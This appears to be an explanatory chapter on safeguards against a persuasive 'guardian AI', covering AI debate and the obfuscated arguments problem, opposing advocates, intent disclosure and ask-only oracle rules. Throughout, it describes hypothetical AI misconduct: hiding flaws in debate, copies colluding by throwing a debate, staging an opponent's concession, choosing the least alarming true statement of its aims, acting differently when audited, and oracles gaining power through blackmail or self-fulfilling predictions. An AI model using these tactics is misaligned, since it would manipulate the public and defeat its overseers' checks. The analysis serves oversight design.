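Even an equally capable opponent can lose to a false argument. In the programming example, the critic could locate the bad step, but a dishonest debater can break its case into pieces so that nobody can tell which piece is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared unprompted in experiments before anyone had a good theory of it.

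Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dishonest debater who claims that an enormous number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

1. The debater divides all the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains one.
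2. The honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess.
3. The dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each.
4. After only six rounds, the opponent has a one-in-a-million chance of having guessed right every time. The judge eventually checks a range with no factor in it, and the dishonest debater wins.

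Both debaters know throughout that the number is not prime. A guardian AI might similarly use thousands of claims about pathogens, orders and screening failures to argue for closing the laboratories. Its opponent could have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by changing the opponent's task. In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its case into claims as before, but the estimator only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. It scores points only if it gets the direction right, and it scores more when the estimate is further off.

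Suppose one claim in ten is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover, because it now has to find an error itself.

Some true arguments also lose under this procedure. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts can't make much difference to the conclusion. A case that rests on two-thirds of a large body of studies is fairly stable, but a chain of fifty steps that must all hold is unstable, because a 2 per cent doubt about each step could, in the worst case, add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The procedure rejects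 unstable arguments whether or not they are true, since it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. This is a serious drawback for a guardian AI, because a correct warning about an unfamiliar danger may well depend on a long chain of reasoning.

The opponent also has to be very capable. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly consulting the prover, and the number of consultations rises steeply with the number of claims in each round. One factor in the formula is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have therefore shown that an opponent with the guardian's own abilities and somewhat more computing effort could hold it in check.

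### Judges with predictable mistakes

The proof also depends on the final human judgement being correct. In 2026 work summarised by Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, which they call judge hacking.

A judge who is nearly always right can still be easy to exploit. Suppose she gets 1 per cent of simple questions wrong. If each debate ended on a random simple question, she would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. But the debaters' choices determine which question a debate ends on, so a debater who knew which questions she gets wrong could try to steer every debate towards them. A more skilled debater would presumably know more of these questions.

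Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries as a partial remedy. Three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time will reach the right verdict by majority vote 78 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with AI panels. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but slightly reduced it on panels of a single model. People differ from each other more than copies of one model do, but they share many biases, and a guardian AI would have had ample opportunity to learn them.

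### The opponent has to keep pace

A simple model shows how much depends on the match between the two sides. Let *G* be the number of points by which the guardian would move a hearer on its own, and *O* the number by which the opponent would move her the other way. If the two effects simply subtract, then:

net shift = *G* − *O*

With 12 points as a round figure for a present-day AI and 7 for a professional canvasser, the net shift would be:

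| Opponent | Guardian moves people 12 points | 24 points | 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| Human professional (7 points) | 5 | 17 | 53 |
| AI that is always half as strong | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| AI that is always 3 points weaker | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI that is equally strong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human opponent looks slightly better than the half-strength AI at first, but then becomes almost useless. An AI that stays half as strong as the guardian reduces its influence by a constant proportion. Only an opponent that keeps the gap from growing limits how large the guardian's advantage can get, and this is harder than it sounds. If persuasive power doubled every two years, an opponent one year behind would have about 71 per cent of the guardian's strength, and the remaining 29 per cent would keep growing in absolute terms as the guardian grew stronger.

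So far the model ignores truth, which means that equally strong opponents would cancel a true warning just as completely as a false one. The assumption behind AI debate is that being right helps. Call this advantage *T*:

net shift if the guardian is right = *G* − *O* + *T*

net shift if the guardian is wrong = *G* − *O* − *T*

Suppose *T*, the advantage of being right, is 5 points. If the two sides are equally strong, hearers move 5 points towards the truth whichever side is right. If the guardian is 3 points stronger, they move 8 points towards it when it is right and 2 points away when it is wrong, so they still move towards the truth in both cases. If the guardian is 20 points stronger, they move 25 points towards it when it is right and 15 points towards it when it is wrong. An opposing advocate therefore protects people from being talked into falsehoods only while the guardian's lead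 is smaller than *T*.

Real arguments will not add and subtract this neatly, and nobody knows how *T* behaves at superhuman levels of skill. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, which suggests that *T* might grow when both sides improve. But it might shrink if the debaters use obfuscated arguments, because a better debater can hide a flaw better. In either case, the opponent still has to keep up with the AI.

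### Who could argue against a guardian AI?

A copy of the guardian would match its skill and continue to match it after every upgrade. But the copy would also share the guardian's goals. If the guardian wanted the laboratories closed, the copy would too, and it could lose on purpose by leaving out its best argument. The two could collude without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the other would do. In AI debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, which should discourage this kind of collusion, but only if the copy cares more about winning than about the laboratories. Even an honest copy would share the guardian's blind spots.

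An AI from a rival company or country would be less likely to have the same goals, but its goals might be just as unwelcome. Two AIs that disagreed about laboratories could easily agree that AIs should have more authority, and Milgrom and Roberts's result gives no protection against a mistake that suits both sides. Goertzel's AI nanny might also prevent anyone from building an equally capable AI to defeat it in argument, because it could treat such a rival as a threat to its work.

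A weaker AI would be easier for people to inspect and therefore to trust, but it would argue less well than the guardian. The rules could favour it to compensate. For example, it might speak last, since Carro and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that the second speaker had a significant advantage when AI debaters took turns. Prover-estimator debate similarly makes the prover find the error. But these advantages are fixed, and the guardian's lead could grow. The guardian might also persuade the weaker AI itself.

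Human advocates are the least likely to collude by design, but they would fall behind the AI soonest. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters still lost to an AI after practising against it. A human advocate with an AI assistant would do better, but the safeguard would then depend on the assistant, which again raises the question of whose AI it is.

An opponent that is persuaded may be worse than one that argues weakly. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that encouraged them to eat more healthily. Some were joined by a second AI called Yuu, which posed as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. In some conversations Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns, and in others it stayed unconvinced. When Yuu was persuaded, participants became noticeably more accepting in the same turn.

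Attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale when Yuu, the second AI, befriended people and was then persuaded than when it befriended them and stayed unconvinced. Compared with having no second AI, an unconvinced Yuu reduced the change by 0.36 points, while a convinced Yuu made no significant difference. A sceptical AI therefore weakened the persuader's influence, but people lost that protection if it gave in. The result may not carry over to a mandatory opposing advocate, because the topic was regular meals, which hardly anyone opposes, and Yuu was a listener rather than an advocate. Still, a guardian AI that could arrange for its opponent to resist for a while and then concede would have good reason to do so.

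The obvious remedy, forbidding the opponent to concede, would deprive hearers of an honest opponent's concession, which is some of the best evidence they could get if the guardian is right.

### Does the opponent have to mean it?

A mandatory advocate opposes the guardian because the rules require it to. Hearers know that it would have opposed any proposal, so they learn nothing from the objection itself. They can learn from its arguments, but they may not listen to those very carefully.

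The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in experiments published in 2001. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas. Those who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held. Perhaps they found it easy to dismiss someone playing a part, and felt they had given the other side a fair hearing. If listeners react similarly to a guardian's official opponent, the safeguard could make them more confident in the guardian's conclusions.

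The Catholic Church, where the term "devil's advocate" comes from, offers weaker evidence. From 1587 an official called the promoter of the faith had to argue against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II removed most of the adversarial part of the job in 1983, and he canonised 482 people during his papacy, several times as many as all the earlier popes of the twentieth century together. Losing the devil's advocate may have lowered standards, but the same reform also made the procedure easier in other ways, and John Paul was keen to have more saints. There is also no independent list of saints against which anyone could check the Church's decisions.

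AI systems show a related difference. Carro and colleagues first recorded which side four AI models took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, then had the models debate these topics. The models won more often when they argued for their own earlier view, but another AI that compared the arguments side by side rated their arguments against that view higher in quality. An assigned AI opponent might therefore write a better case than a sincere one and still persuade fewer people.

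One solution would be to look for sincere opponents. Before each debate, an independent body could consult a range of AIs and human experts and appoint as advocate one who really thought the laboratories should stay open. If it couldn't find any, hearers would learn something from that too. The weakness is that the guardian might already have influenced the experts over months of conversation.

### The opponent doesn't choose the question

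Even an excellent opponent can contest only what the guardian argues for. If the guardian asks whether the laboratories should close this year or next, the opponent can argue well for next year and win, but the laboratories will still close. The guardian also decides which subjects to raise, so it can avoid those on which its opponent would do best.

The rules could let the opponent reject the guardian's question and put its own questions to the same audience. This would help with a badly framed choice, but only if the opponent could see what the guardian was ultimately trying to achieve. A guardian trying to close the laboratories might argue first for a public register of them, then for licences, then for safety standards that few of them could meet. Each proposal could be sensible in itself, and an opponent that considered them one at a time might oppose all three without arguing against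 closure.

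## Does it help to make the AI state what it wants people to conclude?

If the guardian AI had to announce at the start that it wanted the gene-synthesis laboratories closed, its opponent could argue against closure from the first day. Everyone else could judge the public register the AI was campaigning for as a step towards closure.

Intent disclosure tells people which conclusion the AI wants them to reach and how it means to get them there. It is easy to confuse with an identity label, a much weaker rule that tells people only that the speaker is an AI. The guardian's label might read "I am an AI". Its intent disclosure might give the conclusion as "I want you to support closing the laboratories" and the method as "I will describe the worst accidents and leave out the laboratories that never had one".

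The European Union already requires AIs to be identified as AIs, but this seems to do almost nothing to reduce persuasion. Disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its influence in a large experiment published in August 2026. But a more skilled AI would probably keep more influence than that chatbot did, and it isn't clear what a guardian with long-term plans would have to disclose.

### Why a warning might make people harder to persuade

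The usual explanation comes from the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright published in 1994. People learn over a lifetime how others try to influence them, and when they recognise an attempt, they examine it more critically. A notice can trigger this scrutiny, but only if people learn something new from it. A sign saying that a car dealer wants to sell a car wouldn't trigger it, because buyers already know that.

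Knowing what a speaker wants also helps a hearer interpret its silence. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, she can assume that whatever the speaker left out would have hurt its case. This isn't a complete defence, though. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a judge knows what the prosecutor wants and still convicts many innocent people.

Psychologists have tested warnings since the early 1960s, and *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled their experiments. Across 17 experiments, people warned before a persuasive message ended up less convinced than people who got the message alone (*d* = 0.38). This means the two groups' averages differed by 0.38 standard deviations, or about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary, is 25. Benoit's earlier review of 12 experiments found an effect of about the same size.

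But the warnings did not cancel the messages' effect. In seven experiments that allowed the comparison, people who got both a warning and a message moved towards the speaker's position by a *d* of 0.21 relative to people who got neither.

Warnings worked when people had a reason and an opportunity to think. In six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to the audience, the effect of a warning was 0.92 on topics that affected people directly and almost zero on the others. When researchers gave people a distracting task between the warning and the message, the warning no longer protected them. Wood and Quinn conclude that people resist by rehearsing their own views and looking for flaws in the other side's.

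Making the AI state what it wants people to conclude has both benefits and drawbacks. The owner of a gene-synthesis laboratory, warned that the AI wants it shut, would think hard about why it should stay open, whether or not the laboratory was dangerous. A member of the public with other things to worry about might not think about the question at all.

A warning can temporarily help the speaker. In 20 experiments that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people on average moved towards the speaker's position, and they moved furthest when they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people would rather agree in advance than feel gullible later. The early agreement vanished if the researchers cancelled the message, and gave way to resistance once people had heard it. Still, a legislature that has just been told a brilliant AI will argue for closure would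 do well to hear the argument before voting.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but their attitudes shifted about as much as those of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points). Older participants were a partial exception, moving about 3 points less when told the author was an AI than when told it was a human.

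Some earlier studies seemed to show that labels do matter. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially compared with a human expert. The two results are compatible because, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, how highly people rate a political message is a poor guide to how much it changes their views.

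People may be easier to persuade in conversation when they believe the speaker is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The difference may not appear on other topics. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that AI conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised the speaker as an AI.

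The identity label is nevertheless what European law now requires. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies whose AI systems talk directly to people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do, with reminders in riskier settings such as health advice or AI companionship. The guidelines are not binding, but breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

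The Commission also expects AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as negotiating a contract, to name the person they act for. For a commercial agent this comes close to intent disclosure, because anyone who knows that an agent works for the seller can guess its goal. The same disclosure would reveal little about a guardian that acts for everyone.

The label might not reach the guardian's audience. Article 50's rule on conversations doesn't apply when a person prepares their words with an AI's help and then does the talking, so a guardian could avoid the label by briefing sympathetic politicians and letting them speak. There is also an exception for systems that the law authorises to prevent or investigate crimes, and releasing a plague is a crime. The Commission says the duty applies again when the same system does other work, so the exception might cover the guardian's undercover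 investigations but probably not its public campaigns.

The label does very little to limit persuasion, but it may still be useful for other reasons. The Commission wants people to make informed decisions and to rely on AI no more than they should, and people may value knowing what they are talking to even if it doesn't change their minds.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two kinds of notice in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults each rated their view on one of 60 policy issues from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for a set position on behalf of an unnamed campaign. It was instructed to use facts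 and evidence, and not to tell people that it was trying to persuade them.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of about 500. The first group saw no notice. The second saw a card with the EU's official label for AI-generated content, followed by a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with four additions: the position the chatbot would argue for, a warning that it had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this from them, the text of those instructions, and a note that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. The warning also appeared in their banner. Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before they could dismiss a card.

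| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

After adjusting for people's starting views and the different issues, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the label made a difference of 0.06 points, and they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably made so little difference because people already knew what they were talking to. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

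Intent disclosure, which gave people new information, reduced the shift by nearly 7 points, and the estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues. The reduction was equivalent to a *d* of 0.25, somewhat smaller than the 0.38 in the older experiments on warnings. People who had read the disclosure found the conversation more manipulative and argued more against the chatbot in their heads, so disclosure may counteract the passivity that Tomaino found. They also felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, though no angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so the smaller shift was not simply a result of leaving early.

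These results are impressive for a card and a banner, but the same rule would probably help less when applied to a guardian AI, for two reasons.

The disclosure revealed the chatbot's intended conclusion, its method, and its orders to hide its purpose, so nobody can tell which of these made the disclosure work. Learning about the orders would make most people wary, but a guardian that openly stated its aims would have no such orders to reveal. Cain and Banker (2020) criticize older research on similar grounds in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the speaker is lying on purpose. A card that exposes secret instructions has some of the same clarity.

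The chatbot also couldn't adapt to what each person had read, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't tell it which notice that person had seen. They wanted any difference between the groups to come from the notice alone. This was good experimental design, but the chatbot went on hiding a purpose that a third of its audience had just read about. A guardian AI would know what its audience had read, because the rule would require it to tell them.

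The experiment doesn't show whether intent disclosure helps people tell good arguments from bad ones, because it measured support for policies, not the accuracy of beliefs. A notice might halve an AI's chance of convincing a hearer, from 0.9 to 0.45 for a true claim and from 0.3 to 0.15 for a false one. The likelihood ratio would still be 3, so the fact that the AI had convinced someone would be no better evidence that the claim was true than it was without the notice.

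### What a more skilled speaker could do about the notice

If a notice halves an AI's influence, the remaining half would still grow with the AI's skill. If it instead removes a fixed number of points, it would work even less well against a strong persuader, because taking 7 points from 60 leaves 53, while halving leaves 30. An experiment with one chatbot can't settle which is closer to the truth. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr split their issues into a more and a less persuadable half, the notice removed 7.6 points in the more persuadable half and 6.2 in the other. This hints that the reduction grows with the AI's influence, but the difference is far too small to rely on. The notice would cap the AI's influence only if people became more suspicious at the same rate as the AI became more skilled, and most would have no way of knowing how skilled it was.

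A skilled speaker could also plan around the notice. Since warned people look for flaws, the guardian could answer their likely objections before they think of them. It could also tell people to distrust it, then give them true but carefully chosen facts and let them draw the conclusion themselves, because people have little reason to resist a view they believe they reached on their own.

Repetition would probably also weaken the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw it once, and the researchers warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it. The Commission's guidelines call this problem "banner blindness". A guardian that spoke on hundreds of subjects would attach hundreds of notices, and people would soon pay them little attention, as they do with cookie warnings.

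An honest notice could even increase the guardian's influence. The chatbot in the experiment seemed colder to people after researchers exposed it, but a speaker that volunteers its aims may well seem candid. If the guardian stated its aims accurately for ten years, people would have good reason to believe those statements. They might then trust its evidence too, but its record on aims wouldn't justify that, because a speaker can be open about what it wants and still leave out relevant facts.

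Research on human advisers gives another reason for caution. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing a financial conflict of interest could backfire. People did not discount the advice enough, and advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing, partly because they felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate and partly because they expected people to discount what they said.

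Disclosure could leave people worse off. Suppose an adviser who says nothing about her interests puts the risk of an accident at 12 per cent, and her client believes her. If she instead discloses that she gains when he takes the risk seriously, she says 20 per cent to make up for his suspicion. He takes off a quarter and arrives at 15 per cent, which is higher than the figure he would have believed without the disclosure.

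In a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore call the two motives moral licensing and strategic exaggeration. We have no particular reason to expect an AI to feel licensed to mislead people. But strategic exaggeration requires only predicting how much hearers will discount what they are told, and a guardian could predict that better than any human adviser. A ban on false statements would stop the guardian from inflating the figure, but not from dwelling on the worst accident ever recorded.

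Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a study of advisers who had to worry about their reputations, suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Someone who catches a financial adviser exaggerating can hire another, but people who caught the guardian exaggerating might have no alternative.

### Which conclusion would the guardian have to state?

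Rauchfleisch and Jungherr knew the chatbot's intended conclusion because they had written it into its instructions. A guardian AI would have instructions to prevent catastrophes, and would work out for itself what to argue for.

Suppose a guardian AI is arguing for a public register of laboratories as a first step towards closing them. If someone asks what it wants people to conclude, it could truthfully answer that they should support a register, or that they should help to prevent a plague. Neither answer would alarm anyone or reveal that it wants the laboratories closed. If the AI can choose between true descriptions of its aim, it has good reason to choose the one that people will resist least.

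The rule could therefore require the guardian to list every further decision it expects to argue for if people accept the present one. This would reveal a plan to argue for closure, and might be the most useful form of intent disclosure. But the guardian may not have decided yet. Perhaps it will argue for closure only if the register turns up unsafe laboratories. It could then publish which findings would lead it to argue for closure and which would lead it to drop the idea, and people could hold it to these conditions later. However, a plan that depends on ten yes-or-no findings has 1,024 possible outcomes, and a notice that accurately covered them all would be too long to read.

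An AI might also influence people without having a conclusion in mind. Burtell and Woodside observe that systems not built to persuade may still do so in practice. A guardian that meant only to brief the public might still describe accidents more vividly than the benefits of research, and so turn people against the laboratories. If it disclosed that it had no intended conclusion, it would be telling the truth, but people would then be less careful in a case that called for more care.

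One way round this would be to make the guardian disclose the effect it expects, rather than its aim. Before a broadcast about the register, for example, it might have to state that it expects support for closure to rise from 30 to 36 per cent. This would work for an AI with no settled aim, and pollsters could check the forecast afterwards. But the forecast could itself persuade people. In the experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed, people who expected a persuasive message agreed with it in advance more readily if they heard it had convinced previous audiences.

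### Who could check the statement?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a statement of purpose reveals only what the AI's operator chooses to report, and they argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors. An auditor of an ordinary campaign chatbot can compare the statement with the chatbot's written instructions. But a guardian's instructions would match almost any statement, because nearly everything it argued for would be a way of preventing some catastrophe.

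Auditors could instead measure how the guardian changes people's opinions. They might have copies of it discuss the register with several hundred volunteers with different initial views, and ask the volunteers a wide range of related questions before and after. If support for closure rose consistently while the notice mentioned only a register, the notice would be incomplete, whatever the guardian believed about its own aims. Auditors could run this test without knowing what the AI was thinking, but they would have to think of the right questions, and the test would miss an effect that took years to appear. A guardian that recognised the test could also behave differently during it.

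The opposing advocate would have good reason to ask for these tests, and might benefit more from intent disclosure than the public does. Citizens will probably stop reading the notice after seeing it 200 times, but an advocate whose job is to argue against closure would keep reading to find out what the guardian was planning next.

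## What changes if the AI may speak only when asked?

Disclosure and opposing advocates both leave the guardian AI free to argue its case unprompted. A stricter rule would let it discuss the gene-synthesis laboratories only with people who had asked about them. It could not broadcast its case or raise it in a conversation about something else.

An ask-only rule limits how many people the AI reaches, but not how much it persuades each of them. That limit could matter a lot, because AI persuasion currently seems to be held back by limited reach. But the rule still allows long, openly persuasive conversations, and the AI could do a good deal to get people to ask. The rule would also stop the AI from warning people about a danger such as a plague unless someone asked.

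### Oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea at length in 2012. An oracle has no robots and no internet connection, so it can affect the world only through what it tells people.

An AI that speaks only when asked may still gain power through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions several ways an oracle might talk its way to more power, including blackmail, bribery and pretended goodwill. None of these would require it to speak first.

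Even an oracle rewarded only for accurate predictions has an incentive to influence people, because it can earn the reward by making predictions that help bring about the outcomes they predict. Suppose a legislator asks whether the laboratories will still be open in a year, and the oracle answers that they won't, because insurers are about to stop covering them. If the insurers hear this and withdraw coverage, the laboratories may close because of the prediction.

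### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. Someone might ask it, for example, how many dangerous orders the laboratories will fail to catch next year.

1. The oracle produces a number, which nobody has seen yet.
2. A random device decides what happens to the number. Usually people will get to read it, but occasionally, say one time in a hundred, the device hides it from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
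3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits a year, counts the failures and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore:

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true figure, *S* is a score for accuracy, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation of *F*. If 20 and 40 failures are equally likely, an oracle that answers 30 loses 100 points either way, while one that answers 20 loses either 0 or 400, an average of 200.

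The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing a manipulative one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a coin flip to explain the same design, in which the system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

The design works only for questions that the automatic system can mark. "Should the laboratories close?" has no answer that anyone can measure a year later. "Would closing them prevent a plague?" is little better, because the system could mark the answer only if the laboratories actually closed after an erasure.

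The oracle also gives inaccurate answers when reading the answer changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies in a simulation where published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero only for forecasts that nobody read.

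Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer predicting what would happen if nobody read it describes the wrong world for anyone who does read it. The alternative is to ask for a prediction that stays true once people have read it, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. A forecast of 10 per cent could prove accurate by scaring them off, and one of 90 per cent could prove accurate by attracting them. An oracle that picks one forecast therefore influences whether the startup succeeds. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule laid down in advance, so that it has no discretion over the answer.

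The arrangement works better for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. They therefore need to know what will happen if nobody listens. But one warning in a hundred would be lost to an erasure, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say that after an erasure people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and change its answer. Rarer erasures would lose fewer warnings, but the oracle in their experiment learned only from erasures, so it would also learn more slowly.

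Unlike this kind of oracle, a guardian AI has a mandate to prevent plagues, so it gains from influencing people whether or not anybody scores its answers. Letting it speak only when asked would give it fewer opportunities to persuade people but would not change its motive.

### Eight weeks of hints or one open argument

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla's field experiment on covert persuasion, published in November 2026, shows how much those opportunities might matter. The researchers built a chatbot service similar to commercial ones, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

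For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It argued in only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when a topic such as jobs or taxes gave it a natural opening. The other 1,738 people used an ordinary version. For the final survey, the researchers assigned 632 of these to one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and everybody else to a chat about a harmless subject such as autumn. About 81 per cent of each group took part in that survey.

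The covert arguments shifted attitudes about a tenth as much as the single open conversation did (0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36). On a five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points.

After five weeks, the covert chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of its users, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent had encountered the subject. But rarity explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect was just 0.068 even on people who received the intended argument. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

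An ask-only rule would therefore ban the weaker method and allow the stronger one. But the result may not apply to people who ask for the open conversation, because the researchers assigned it to participants as part of a paid survey. People who sought out a guardian's opinion might be undecided and easy to persuade, or they might be politically engaged, and the researchers note that such people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

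A preliminary test in the same study comes a little closer to a requested conversation, because participants raised the subject themselves, although on instruction. The researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to be balanced or to favour social media. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

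The average effect on a population depends on how many people ask and how far each person's views shift. If requested conversations worked as well as assigned ones, they would have the same average effect as eight weeks of covert argument once 9.4 per cent of people had asked for one (0.094 × 0.36 ≈ 0.034).

### How many people would ask?

Americans rarely ask chatbots for political advice. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing, and that only 3 per cent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), in one week before the elections 0.51 per cent of US conversations were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent the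 user asked whom or what to vote for.

These are shares of conversations, though, and the share of people who ask at least once could be far higher. Someone who talks to a chatbot 20 times a week has about 1,000 conversations a year, and half a per cent of those is five.

People also ask more when they have a decision to make. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5 per cent of US conversations were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share. Users were much more likely to want help choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races, than in prominent ones. A legislature that knew little about gene synthesis and had to vote on it next week would presumably have many questions.

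Dislike of AI persuasion may not keep people away either. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. Their interest in talking averaged slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale, with no detectable difference between a person and a chatbot, though they rated the chatbot a little over half a point less acceptable. So an ask-only rule would spare people AI outreach they object to, but their objections alone would probably not protect them from AI persuasion.

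If the share of people who ask stayed fixed, the rule would cap the AI's direct influence. With 5 per cent asking, even an AI that convinced all of them would change only five minds in a hundred. This would substantially limit a superhuman persuader, but changing four minds in a hundred was enough to defeat Goertzel's majority clause. The rule protects a small body less, because the AI could win a majority in a 100-member legislature if 51 members asked it for advice.

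The share is also unlikely to stay fixed. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, which seems right for today's chatbots. But people return to an adviser who gives good answers, so a more capable guardian would attract more questions without breaking any rule.

### Why lawyers may not solicit clients in person

American lawyers already work under a similar rule. Albert Ohralik, a lawyer, heard about a car accident and visited an injured 18-year-old in hospital to offer his services. Ohio's courts suspended him, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978).

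The Court reasoned that people can take their time over an advertisement or ignore it, while a lawyer at the bedside can press for an answer on the spot, usually with no witnesses. It described a lawyer as "a professional trained in the art of persuasion". Because of these dangers, a state could ban the practice without proving that a particular client had been harmed. A rule that doesn't require such proof would be useful in regulating a guardian AI, since hardly anyone could prove afterwards that a conversation had manipulated them.

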